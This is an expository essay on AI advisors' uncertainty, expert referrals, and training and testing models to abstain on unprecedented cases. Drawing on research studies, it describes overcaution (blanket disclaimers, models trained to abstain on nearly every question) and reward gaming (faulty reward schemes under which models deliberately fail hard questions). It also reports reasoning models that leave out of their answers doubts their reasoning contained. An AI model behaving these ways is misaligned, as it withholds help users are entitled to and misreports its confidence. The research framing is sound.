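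In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and came in three lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer and when it was longer, although longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The woman may therefore trust the long reply from the previous section partly because it is long.

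Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, readers' confidence in the model's answers was closer to how often the answers were right, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, since most readers didn't know enough to improve on the model's. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps a user who can look elsewhere or wait, so a statement of doubt should come with a way to check the answer.

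In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users and found that they disagreed about what an AI's confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. For example, if an answer contains 20 claims, "85% confident" could mean that 17 of them are true, or that there is an 85% chance that all of them are. One user thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, and users who believe this may not check it themselves.

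Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. Some carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same small amount. Participants had nothing at stake and each saw only one answer, so people who use an advisor every day might respond more strongly to signs of confidence, or learn to ignore them.

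People's trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale when they learned that an answer was wrong, but rose by only about 0.5 when they learned that it was right. High confidence in a wrong answer did more damage than low confidence in a right one, and Warren and colleagues suggest that developers err on the side of caution. That may protect a company's reputation, but it won't help users if the AI then expresses the same doubt about every answer.

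### Putting the caveat on the doubtful claim

Suppose an advisor's reply contains ten claims. Nine each have a 1% chance of being wrong, one has a 40% chance, and the user has time to check two. If the reply ends with "AI can make mistakes", the user has to pick two at random and will find 20% of the errors on average. If the advisor marks the doubtful claim, the user can check it and one other, and will find about 84% on average.

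The benefit of marking a claim depends on how well the advisor can recognise which of its claims is weak. If it marks one of the nine safe claims by mistake, the user will find only about 13% of the errors, fewer than with the general warning.

In one experiment, a general warning worked better than more specific ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars, first on their own and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw coloured highlighting on words the model was unsure of. Only the reminder helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice, and only on the logic questions.

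The result is a reason not to assume that more detail is always better, but the highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability, rather than doubtful claims. A model may give "often", "usually" and "commonly" a third of the probability each, even if all three would state the same fact. Each participant also saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may stop noticing a fixed warning after seeing it many times.

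*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) came closer to testing doubt about individual claims. Its 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Depending on their group, they saw no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on each word. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw a score for each step checked less, opening links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. None of the displays made people more accurate.

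GPT-4o mini generated the scores for each step itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such scores are often overconfident. People may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Flaws that readers can see may work better than scores. In an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

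Marking a claim may also do more good if the advisor explains why it is doubtful and what to do about it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for long answers, putting the most important doubts first. Eighteen people tried both the tool and a simpler display that showed only confidence. They checked answers more efficiently with the tool and found the work less demanding. The study was small and run by the tool's developers, but their earlier interviews suggest why the tool might help. Readers tended to doubt the whole text in fields they didn't know, without being able to question any particular point. A user with an unprecedented problem is likely to be in that position.

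If the advisor had found the four invented near cases, it could answer the woman's question like this:

> I can only give you a rough estimate, because I found nobody with both diseases who took everolimus. The nearest cases I found are four people with tuberous sclerosis and scarred livers, one of whom had serious side effects. I get a risk of about 13% if I combine those cases with what doctors know about tuberous sclerosis patients in general, and about 29% if I combine them with what doctors know about people with scarred livers. I'm least sure which group you resemble more, and your liver specialist can help with that by looking at your latest results. I took the count of four from a patient registry and could have misread an entry, so I'd like your doctor to check it before you rely on either figure.

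## Sending the user to an expert

From a reply that ends "I am not a doctor", the woman with two diseases would learn something about the advisor but nothing about her next step. That sentence is a disclaimer. It would be just as true at the end of a reply about hay fever, so it can't help her judge this one. A referral names the kind of person or body to consult, gives the reason and lists what to bring. A good one also covers how soon to go. Hers could read:

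> Before you start everolimus, ask your neurologist to speak to the doctor who treats your Wilson disease. They need to agree on the dose, because your liver and your carbamazepine affect the drug in opposite ways. If you haven't started everolimus, this can wait until your next appointment. Bring a list of your medicines with doses, your latest liver results and blood counts, and the dates when you tried to stop carbamazepine. If you become confused, vomit blood or have a seizure lasting more than five minutes, call an ambulance.

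Timing can matter more than the choice of expert. In Scotland, an injured person generally has three years to start a court action, so the woman with the broken mug could find an excellent solicitor and still lose her claim because she contacted them too late.

### Rules on regulated advice

The law partly reserves some advice for licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells its models to give users information on such matters but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. The model should add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to seek qualified help, or both.

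OpenAI's examples set a higher standard than that wording, which a bare disclaimer would satisfy. In one, a user who gets dizzy when standing up too quickly asks what is wrong. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing). The preferred reply gives the same condition as the typical explanation, lists common causes such as dehydration and certain medicines, and suggests standing up slowly. It then recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, or if the user has another condition that could explain it.

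OpenAI also rejects replies built around a disclaimer. One begins "I'm not a licensed financial advisor" and gives only generalities about whether to buy a stock. Another, to a user who is thinking about suicide, begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one". OpenAI rejects this reply even though it includes a crisis line, so a referral doesn't make a dismissive answer acceptable.

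The dizziness reply works because the complaint is common, so the model can name a likely cause and any family doctor can take over. Neither is true of the woman's question about everolimus, and "consult a doctor" would leave her to work out which doctor to see and what to ask.

The rule is at what OpenAI calls the developer level, so a hospital that builds a tool for its own doctors can switch it off, but a patient can't do so by typing "skip the warnings".

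In autumn 2025, people on LinkedIn claimed that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from giving medical or legal advice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI denied this. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's medical AI work, said ChatGPT was never a substitute for professional advice but could still help people understand medical and legal questions. The rumour followed an update to OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid customers to provide tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Those policies govern how people use the product, while the Spec governs how the model replies.

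Under the October 2026 version of the Spec, models should also act with care, which according to Newsroom America includes following relevant professional norms and attending to the circumstances of the people affected. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. On that principle, an advisor can urge the woman to see her specialists but shouldn't withhold what it knows until she has.

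Anthropic worries more about excessive caution. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude lists failures to avoid, including answering medical, legal and financial questions poorly out of needless caution. Anthropic also warns that training Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might teach it a broader habit of protecting itself at the user's expense. But whatever a business using Claude instructs, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

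Automatic referrals also hide urgency. A model that recommends a doctor after every answer gives users no way to tell which recommendation is urgent.

Models don't always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' published standards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but less often with the rule on regulated advice. GPT-4.1 is long out of date, and Constantin reports that OpenAI is still testing new training methods to teach its models the values in the latest Spec.

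### Disclaimers have nearly vanished

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each model 500 common medical questions, three times each, and looked for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

| Year of the models' release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
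| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The yearly averages make the decline in disclaimers look steadier than it was. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. That year's other eight models averaged about 1.3%, so most companies had already dropped disclaimers by then. The figure for 2022 comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone.

Disclaimers were also badly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, the subject of the woman's question. Models that read medical images did better, giving more disclaimers on high-risk images than on low-risk ones.

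Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer that reflects how serious the case is. Their figures can't show whether users became worse off, because they deliberately didn't count advice to consult a doctor. A model that replaced "I am an AI" with "see a liver specialist this week" would have scored zero, even though its answer had improved. They also tested the models through the API, whereas people who use ChatGPT see a standing notice to check important facts.

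### Do chatbots get people to the right care?

In a randomised study first released in 2025, Bean and colleagues came closer to measuring what happens to users. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

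When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time. They chose the right course at most 44.2% of the time, no more often than the control group. Users often left out details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

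In these results, the models were far better at identifying a disease than at judging how soon someone should get help, so an advisor may get the diagnosis right and still misjudge the urgency. Users also missed correct suggestions in the middle of a conversation, so an advisor should put an urgent referral in the first line of its reply. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions.

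A 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, on 60 cases with many variations. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. For example, it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well. An unprecedented case is unlikely to look like a textbook emergency, so the failures matter more here than the successes.

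These studies covered everyday questions and known conditions, and none examined unprecedented cases separately. A model that misjudges the urgency of a known condition has even less evidence to use when there are no comparable cases.

### When an ordinary professional is not enough

Where the advisor should send the user depends on what information it lacks. A family doctor or high-street solicitor usually won't know of any comparable cases either. A specialist centre may have unpublished ones, and its staff know whom else to ask.

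| Problem | Where to go | What they accept, and how to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| An illness nobody can explain | The Undiagnosed Diseases Network in the United States | People with abnormal findings but no diagnosis after thorough testing. They apply online, with a clinician's letter that summarises the case. |
| Known rare diseases in a new combination | A European Reference Network, which links specialist hospitals across countries | A case file from the patient's own doctor. Patients can't apply themselves. |
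| A tax question that published guidance doesn't settle | HMRC, the British tax authority | A written request with all the facts, the guidance the taxpayer has read and the exact point in doubt. |
| An injury claim without precedent | A solicitor who handles defective products, who can ask an advocate for a written opinion | Anyone can search the Law Society of Scotland's directory of solicitors. |
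| A software fault nobody has reported | The maintainers, for example those of the free database PostgreSQL | A report from anyone, through a web form, with exact steps, output and version numbers. |
| An old machine without documents | The manufacturer, or the company that bought it | The model and serial numbers, photographs and a description of the planned change. |

Sending people to the wrong organization can delay help by months. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network found a diagnosis for 132 of the first 382 patients it finished evaluating, but it would probably turn the woman away because she already has two diagnoses. A European Reference Network would suit her question better, because its specialists can discuss a file online and separate networks cover rare liver diseases and rare epilepsies. But she lives in China, so her doctors would have to use the national network of rare disease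 hospitals that the government set up in 2019. An advisor needs to know where a user lives before it names an organization, and should check the organization's website for current rules.

Advance rulings have a narrow scope. HMRC charges nothing but can refuse to answer if it sees no real uncertainty. The American equivalent, a private letter ruling, normally costs tens of thousands of dollars, though people with lower incomes pay less. Other taxpayers can't rely on it. No authority will rule in advance on whether the designer of a mug owes compensation. The woman in Glasgow can get only an opinion, which won't bind a court.

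### A note for the expert

Specialists have little time, and a user may forget half of what the advisor found. The advisor can therefore draft a page for the user to check and hand over. For the woman with two diseases, it could look like this:

> This note is for my neurologist and liver specialist. An AI model drafted it, and I have checked the facts against my records. I am 28. I have had Wilson disease since I was 13, have a scarred liver and take penicillamine. My seizures began at 16. Carbamazepine controls them, and they came back both times I tried to stop it. Doctors found tuberous sclerosis during a hospital stay that began in December 2024. I have attached my latest liver results and blood counts. The model searched PubMed and Web of Science for both disease names together and found one patient, who did not take an mTOR inhibitor and is probably me. It did not search drug-safety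 databases or patient registries. Do I need an mTOR inhibitor now? If so, what dose should I start on, and when should I have the first blood test? Could everolimus interfere with my copper treatment? The model's guesses are that my liver may affect the level of everolimus more than carbamazepine does, and that everolimus and penicillamine together may lower my blood counts more than either alone.

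Without the words "probably me", a doctor who found the published report could think it described a second patient. The list of places the model didn't search shows a colleague where to start looking.

The guesses come last so the doctors can form their own view first. In the Chinese study of rare blood diseases, a wrong list from a model misled some doctors. PostgreSQL's maintainers similarly ask people to "state all the facts and only facts", because a user who doesn't know the program's internals will probably guess wrong. A developer who sends the maintainers a note like this one should leave out the guesses, or add them only after a complete account of the fault.

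A polished note can also waste an expert's time. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless ones, many written with AI. The user should check every fact in the note before sending it and be able to answer questions about it.

### Objections to referring people

Critics can fairly say that "see a professional" often protects the developer more than the user. One way to check is to remove the referral and see whether anything useful is left. Nothing is left of the refusal that told the woman only to speak to "a qualified healthcare professional", which spared the developer a risk without helping her. A referral that gives her a question to ask a named kind of specialist is hard to explain as self-protection, because it commits the advisor to claims that the specialist could find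 to be wrong.

Many people can't pay a solicitor, and some live hundreds of miles from the nearest specialist. An advisor can often suggest a cheaper first step. A pharmacist can check two drugs for known interactions, a law clinic or Citizens Advice office may see the woman with the mug for free, and a patient organisation may know which hospitals accept referrals from far away. The advisor should also explain what is safe to do while waiting and which changes would make the matter urgent. If no expert is within reach, the advisor should share what information it has, because withholding it won't help the user reach one. It should still refuse to guess at something like a safe speed for the old pump.

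The expert may have no precedent either, which removes one reason for the referral but leaves several others. A doctor can examine the woman, measure the level of everolimus in her blood, change the dose and see her again in two weeks. An engineer can open the pump and measure the wear. Both can call colleagues, and both, unlike an AI advisor, answer to an employer, a regulator or a court if they are careless. The Stanford doctors who treated the girl with lupus also had no precedent, but they had the authority to act on what they found in their hospital's records.

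Experts can also be too sure of themselves, as the Israeli research on difficult X-rays found. An advisor can prepare the user for this by suggesting a question for the appointment: "Have you seen a case like mine, and if not, what are you basing your advice on?"

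## Training models to admit that a case is unfamiliar

An advisor can give the woman with two diseases a useful referral only if it recognises that her case is unfamiliar. Developers can train a model to do this, or they can leave the model unchanged and add a rule that withholds its doubtful answers. Researchers have mostly tried both approaches on small open models and on questions with known answers, so a key question for each method is whether it still works on questions unlike those used to develop it.

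### Learning from "I don't know" answers

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, uses examples to teach a model when to say "I don't know". Developers ask the model a set of training questions, keep the correct answers to those it gets right, and replace the other answers with "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model on the result. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment used the same idea. A drawback is that an "I don't know" label becomes wrong if later training teaches the model the answer.

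*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared R-Tuning with a simple alternative on three models and three sets of factual questions. The alternative involved no extra training. It sampled several answers to each question and withheld an answer if the samples disagreed too much in meaning. The researchers set the cut-off so that both methods answered the same number of questions. The R-Tuning models had learned from examples to abstain, but they were worse at choosing which questions to abstain on. On average, 29.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% for the alternative.

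### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning needs no "I don't know" labels, because developers can score whatever the model writes. In the method of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score.

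This reward favours honesty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The square bracket multiplies out to p − 2pq + q², so the whole expression equals 2pq − q², or

p² − (q − p)²

The squared term is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, the true probability of being right, and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is p. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36 on average if it says 60%, but only 0.27 if it says 90%. A model that states p receives p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

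The proof depends on the balance between the two terms. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average, while a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with only the Brier penalty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

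If the penalty is counted twice, an honest model with probability p of being right expects a reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model does better by failing hard questions on purpose. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the hardest questions was 21% with a reward for correctness alone, 20% with a single Brier penalty and under 10% with a double one. Models trained with such faulty rewards sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. An advisor with this flaw would give up first on unfamiliar cases, where its chance of being right is lowest.

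Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked information it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 37 percentage points after ordinary reinforcement learning and 3 points with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63% and 62%). Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

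Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Under this score, a model also does best on average by reporting its actual confidence. To keep training from making the answers worse, they fixed each answer first and rewarded only the confidence that followed. They also capped the confidence just below 100%, because a wrong answer at exactly 100% would carry an infinite penalty. Training on trivia questions reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error on such questions from 35 points to 2.

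A user can't tell from a single confidence percentage which claim in an answer to check. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to give a confidence score to each claim in a mathematical solution. They knew only whether the final answer was right, so they combined the claim scores into one score for the whole solution. They first did this by multiplying. Ten claims at 80% then give the solution 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%, which may be fair if the solution is wrong, but no individual claim looks doubtful. Using the lowest claim score instead pushes the model to single out its weakest claim. With this version, a correct claim scored higher than an incorrect one about 79% of the time, compared with 62% before training and 50% for guessing.

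### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also use the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues as a training reward. In Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), *Honesty over Accuracy*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty. The researchers trained separate copies of a small model with different penalties, using short medical exam questions with a median length of 9 words. They then tested the copies on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient in a median of 114 words. These are the results for every 100 MedQA questions:

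| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 42.8 | 32.8 | 24.4 | 56.6% |
| 2 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 74.0 | 72.8% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 94.4 | 85.7% |

The trained models also abstained when questions came in a new format, but they lost many right answers by doing so. Compared with the model that always answered, the one trained with a penalty of 5 gave about 47 fewer wrong answers and about 48 fewer right ones. If an error does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, this raises the score from −185 points to 0.8, which is only slightly better than the 0 a model would score by never answering. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 99.5% of the questions.

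Models trained with milder penalties were better at declining the questions they were likely to get wrong. On the questions that the penalty-1 model usually declined, the model without a penalty was right only 36% of the time, well below its overall 52.5%. On those that the penalty-5 model declined, it was right 51% of the time. In mathematics, a strict model declined about a third of the problems, and the model without a penalty solved 75% of those. An advisor trained this strictly might refuse to tell the woman that carbamazepine speeds up the breakdown of everolimus, even though it could have answered correctly.

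Training can also make a model abstain far more than its penalty justifies. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain that if a model answers a question with probability a, the reward changes a with a force proportional to a(1 − a). Developers usually add a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, which contains the same factor. Both forces are therefore weak when the model rarely answers. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time.

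If answering everything loses points early in training, the model starts to abstain. As it abstains more, both forces weaken, including any push back towards questions it can answer. Its average reward still rises from a negative number towards zero, so the developer's chart shows steady progress. The proof covers simplified models that use one shared signal to decide whether to answer, and doesn't fully cover ordinary language models. But in Che and colleagues' experiments, within ten training steps, language models stopped answering questions they could still solve.

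A model that abstains too often early in training can recover. One of Mohamadi and colleagues' models abstained on 97% of easy logic puzzles early in training, but later on only 10%. Another, trained with twice the penalty, ended up abstaining on everything. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, as Damani and colleagues did, and then using software to withhold the low-confidence answers.

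### Letting the user set the threshold

A person choosing a film can accept more errors than a person choosing a drug, so one fixed level of caution won't suit everyone. Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, setting the threshold at random in each example. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was.

They then had the model state a confidence q and treated it as abstaining whenever the threshold t was above q. They rescaled the reward to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best decision unchanged. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. This is Damani and colleagues' reward. If the model states its confidence honestly, the user or developer can therefore choose any threshold later.

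*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the threshold in the prompt had no effect. The training method samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are "I don't know". The rewards are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, and −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9, but both pairs become −1 and +1 after this step. The division removes the only information showing that errors now carry a larger penalty.

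He and colleagues removed the division and, as training went on, scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that huge penalties wouldn't dominate. After these changes, their small model became more cautious when the prompt requested higher accuracy. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate on eight sets of questions rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. A user who asked for 90% accuracy would therefore still have received only about 81% on average.

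### Abstention without special training

Users of a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and told them that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so the model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. The prompt also listed five principles, one of which was to make no assumptions without evidence.

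The researchers tested three models on questions about obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess, to learn whether abstaining had prevented an error. GPT-5 mini abstained on 64% of the questions it would have gotten wrong and answered 81% of those it would have gotten right. Of the answers it gave, 36% were wrong, compared with 53% under an ordinary prompt. Merely adding an "I don't know" option to the prompt was less reliable. With that option, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

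Zong and colleagues score abstention by adding the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of right answers kept, then subtracting 1. On average, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher than the best alternative that answered the same number of questions. For GPT-5 mini, however, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence scored slightly higher (0.48 against 0.44).

Mohamadi and colleagues had much less success with prompts. They told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. One likely reason is that their prompts gave no points for abstaining. Zong and colleagues found that the points for abstaining had the strongest effect on behaviour. The questions also differed. Many of Mohamadi and colleagues' questions were school arithmetic, where a model has more reason to be confident.

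Zhang and colleagues train a model only to answer correctly and leave abstention to a separate tool that estimates confidence. Their most consistent tool was a probe, a small program that learns from a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. They compared this combination with TruthRL, which trains a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. When both methods answered the same number of questions, the share of wrong answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower with Zhang and colleagues' method.

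The researchers also found that TruthRL's advantage over an untrained model came from giving more right answers, not from choosing better when to abstain. The original model would have got about 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. The figure was 85% when the researchers left the model untrained and withheld answers on which its samples disagreed. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining it usually altered the share of questions it answered by less than 5 percentage points, whereas a developer who uses a separate tool to withhold answers can simply move the cut-off.

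However, the separate tool can fail on unfamiliar questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a probe on trivia, and its calibration error was 2 points on trivia, 21 on medical exam questions and 48 on common-sense questions. An advisor with such a probe might have excellent test results and still fail to flag a wrong answer about an unusual patient.

### What a statistical guarantee leaves out

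Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer a way to choose the cut-off with a guarantee. The developer collects calibration cases, which are questions with known answers, and records the model's uncertainty and errors on them. For each possible cut-off, the developer counts the n answers that pass it and calculates an upper limit on their true error rate:

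errors/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

γ is the chance that the limit is too low. The developer then uses the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping this limit below the acceptable error rate. If no cut-off qualifies, the method reports that the model can't meet the target.

Suppose a developer wants an error rate of at most 10%, with 95% certainty, and compares ten cut-offs fixed in advance. The 5% risk of failure is split equally among the ten, so γ is 0.5% for each. If 2,000 answers pass a cut-off and 100 of them are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is 5% + 3.6% = 8.6%, and the cut-off qualifies. If only 200 answers pass and 10 are wrong, the limit is 5% + 11.5% = 16.5%, and it doesn't. Dong and Shinnou also give an exact formula that is usually less strict with small numbers.

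The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. A new kind of case breaks this assumption. Suppose that, among the answers that pass, 98% concern familiar cases and 8% of those are wrong, while 2% concern unfamiliar cases and 90% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 9.6%, which is within the guaranteed limit of 10%. If a new drug then leads to more unusual questions and the unfamiliar share grows to 10%, the overall error rate rises to 16.2% and the guarantee no longer holds.

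Even before that change, the guarantee, like good average calibration, was no use to people with unfamiliar cases. A separate guarantee for patients like the woman would require known outcomes for hundreds of such patients, and her case is unfamiliar because those records don't exist.

### Does the training carry over?

Several of these studies measured confidence on subjects the training had not covered. The table gives calibration error in percentage points, before and after training.

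| Study | Subject in training | New subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Questions about supplied paragraphs | Average of six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science | 40 | 21 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Trivia | Medical exams | 45 | 11 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Trivia | Common sense | 28 | 29 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mathematics | Obscure facts | 82 | 46 |

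Some of the skill carries over. Ordinary reinforcement learning made Damani and colleagues' model worse on the six new sets, with an error of 46 points, so the choice of reward matters beyond the training subject. But Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high and that their model can still be very confident in two contradictory answers.

The medical result is weaker than it looks, because even after training, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 66% of the time. Its stated confidence was therefore still a poor guide to whether any single answer was right. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects, and their model became better at ranking its answers. But it got only 6% of the obscure facts right, and its error of 46 points means its average confidence was still around 50%.

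Every question in these new subjects had a known answer, and reinforcement learning depends on such answers. No one knows how the woman will respond to everolimus, so a developer can't reward a model for predicting her response correctly or for giving it the right probability.

Developers can still create training examples by hiding evidence, as Damani and colleagues did by removing paragraphs. They then have to decide which reply to reward. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "not enough information" with full confidence or offer a guess with almost none. If the scoring accepts only the hidden answer, guessing earns more reward. For an advisor, "not enough information" is the better reply when the evidence is missing, because it is true and tells the user what to look for. The scoring would have to count that reply as right when the evidence is missing and wrong when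 it is present, or the model would learn to give it every time.

A missing paragraph is more like a record that a search failed to find than like a new combination, where the model has plenty of information about each part. To train for new combinations, developers could take two drugs that researchers studied first separately and later together, give the model only the earlier studies, and score its stated confidence against the later result. The later study would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might remember it.

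## Testing models on cases without precedent

Testing has the same problem as training, because an unprecedented case has no known correct answer to check against. Researchers have instead measured related things, such as whether a model abstains when a question has no answer, or whether doctors approve of its reply.

### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions leave out a necessary fact. For example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others are unclear about what the user wants, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The mathematics and science sets include both the original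 problems and copies without the necessary facts, so a model can't do well by always abstaining.

The models often answered when they should have abstained, though they seldom abstained without a reason. They did best on questions with no known answer, the type closest to an unprecedented case. This result is only partly reassuring, because such questions are often easy to recognise. Obviously nobody knows what a medieval king dreamed on a particular night, but the woman's question about everolimus looks like thousands of drug questions that do have answers. On one set of medical questions with missing details, the models almost never abstained.

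Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. Their written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate that a problem can't be solved, but their answers to the user omit this. The likely cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. In one family of open models with a version released from each training stage, abstention got worse at the stage that used such rewards.

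Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and newer models are much better at abstaining on at least one test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. It adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives 0 for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100. In November 2025 the best model scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

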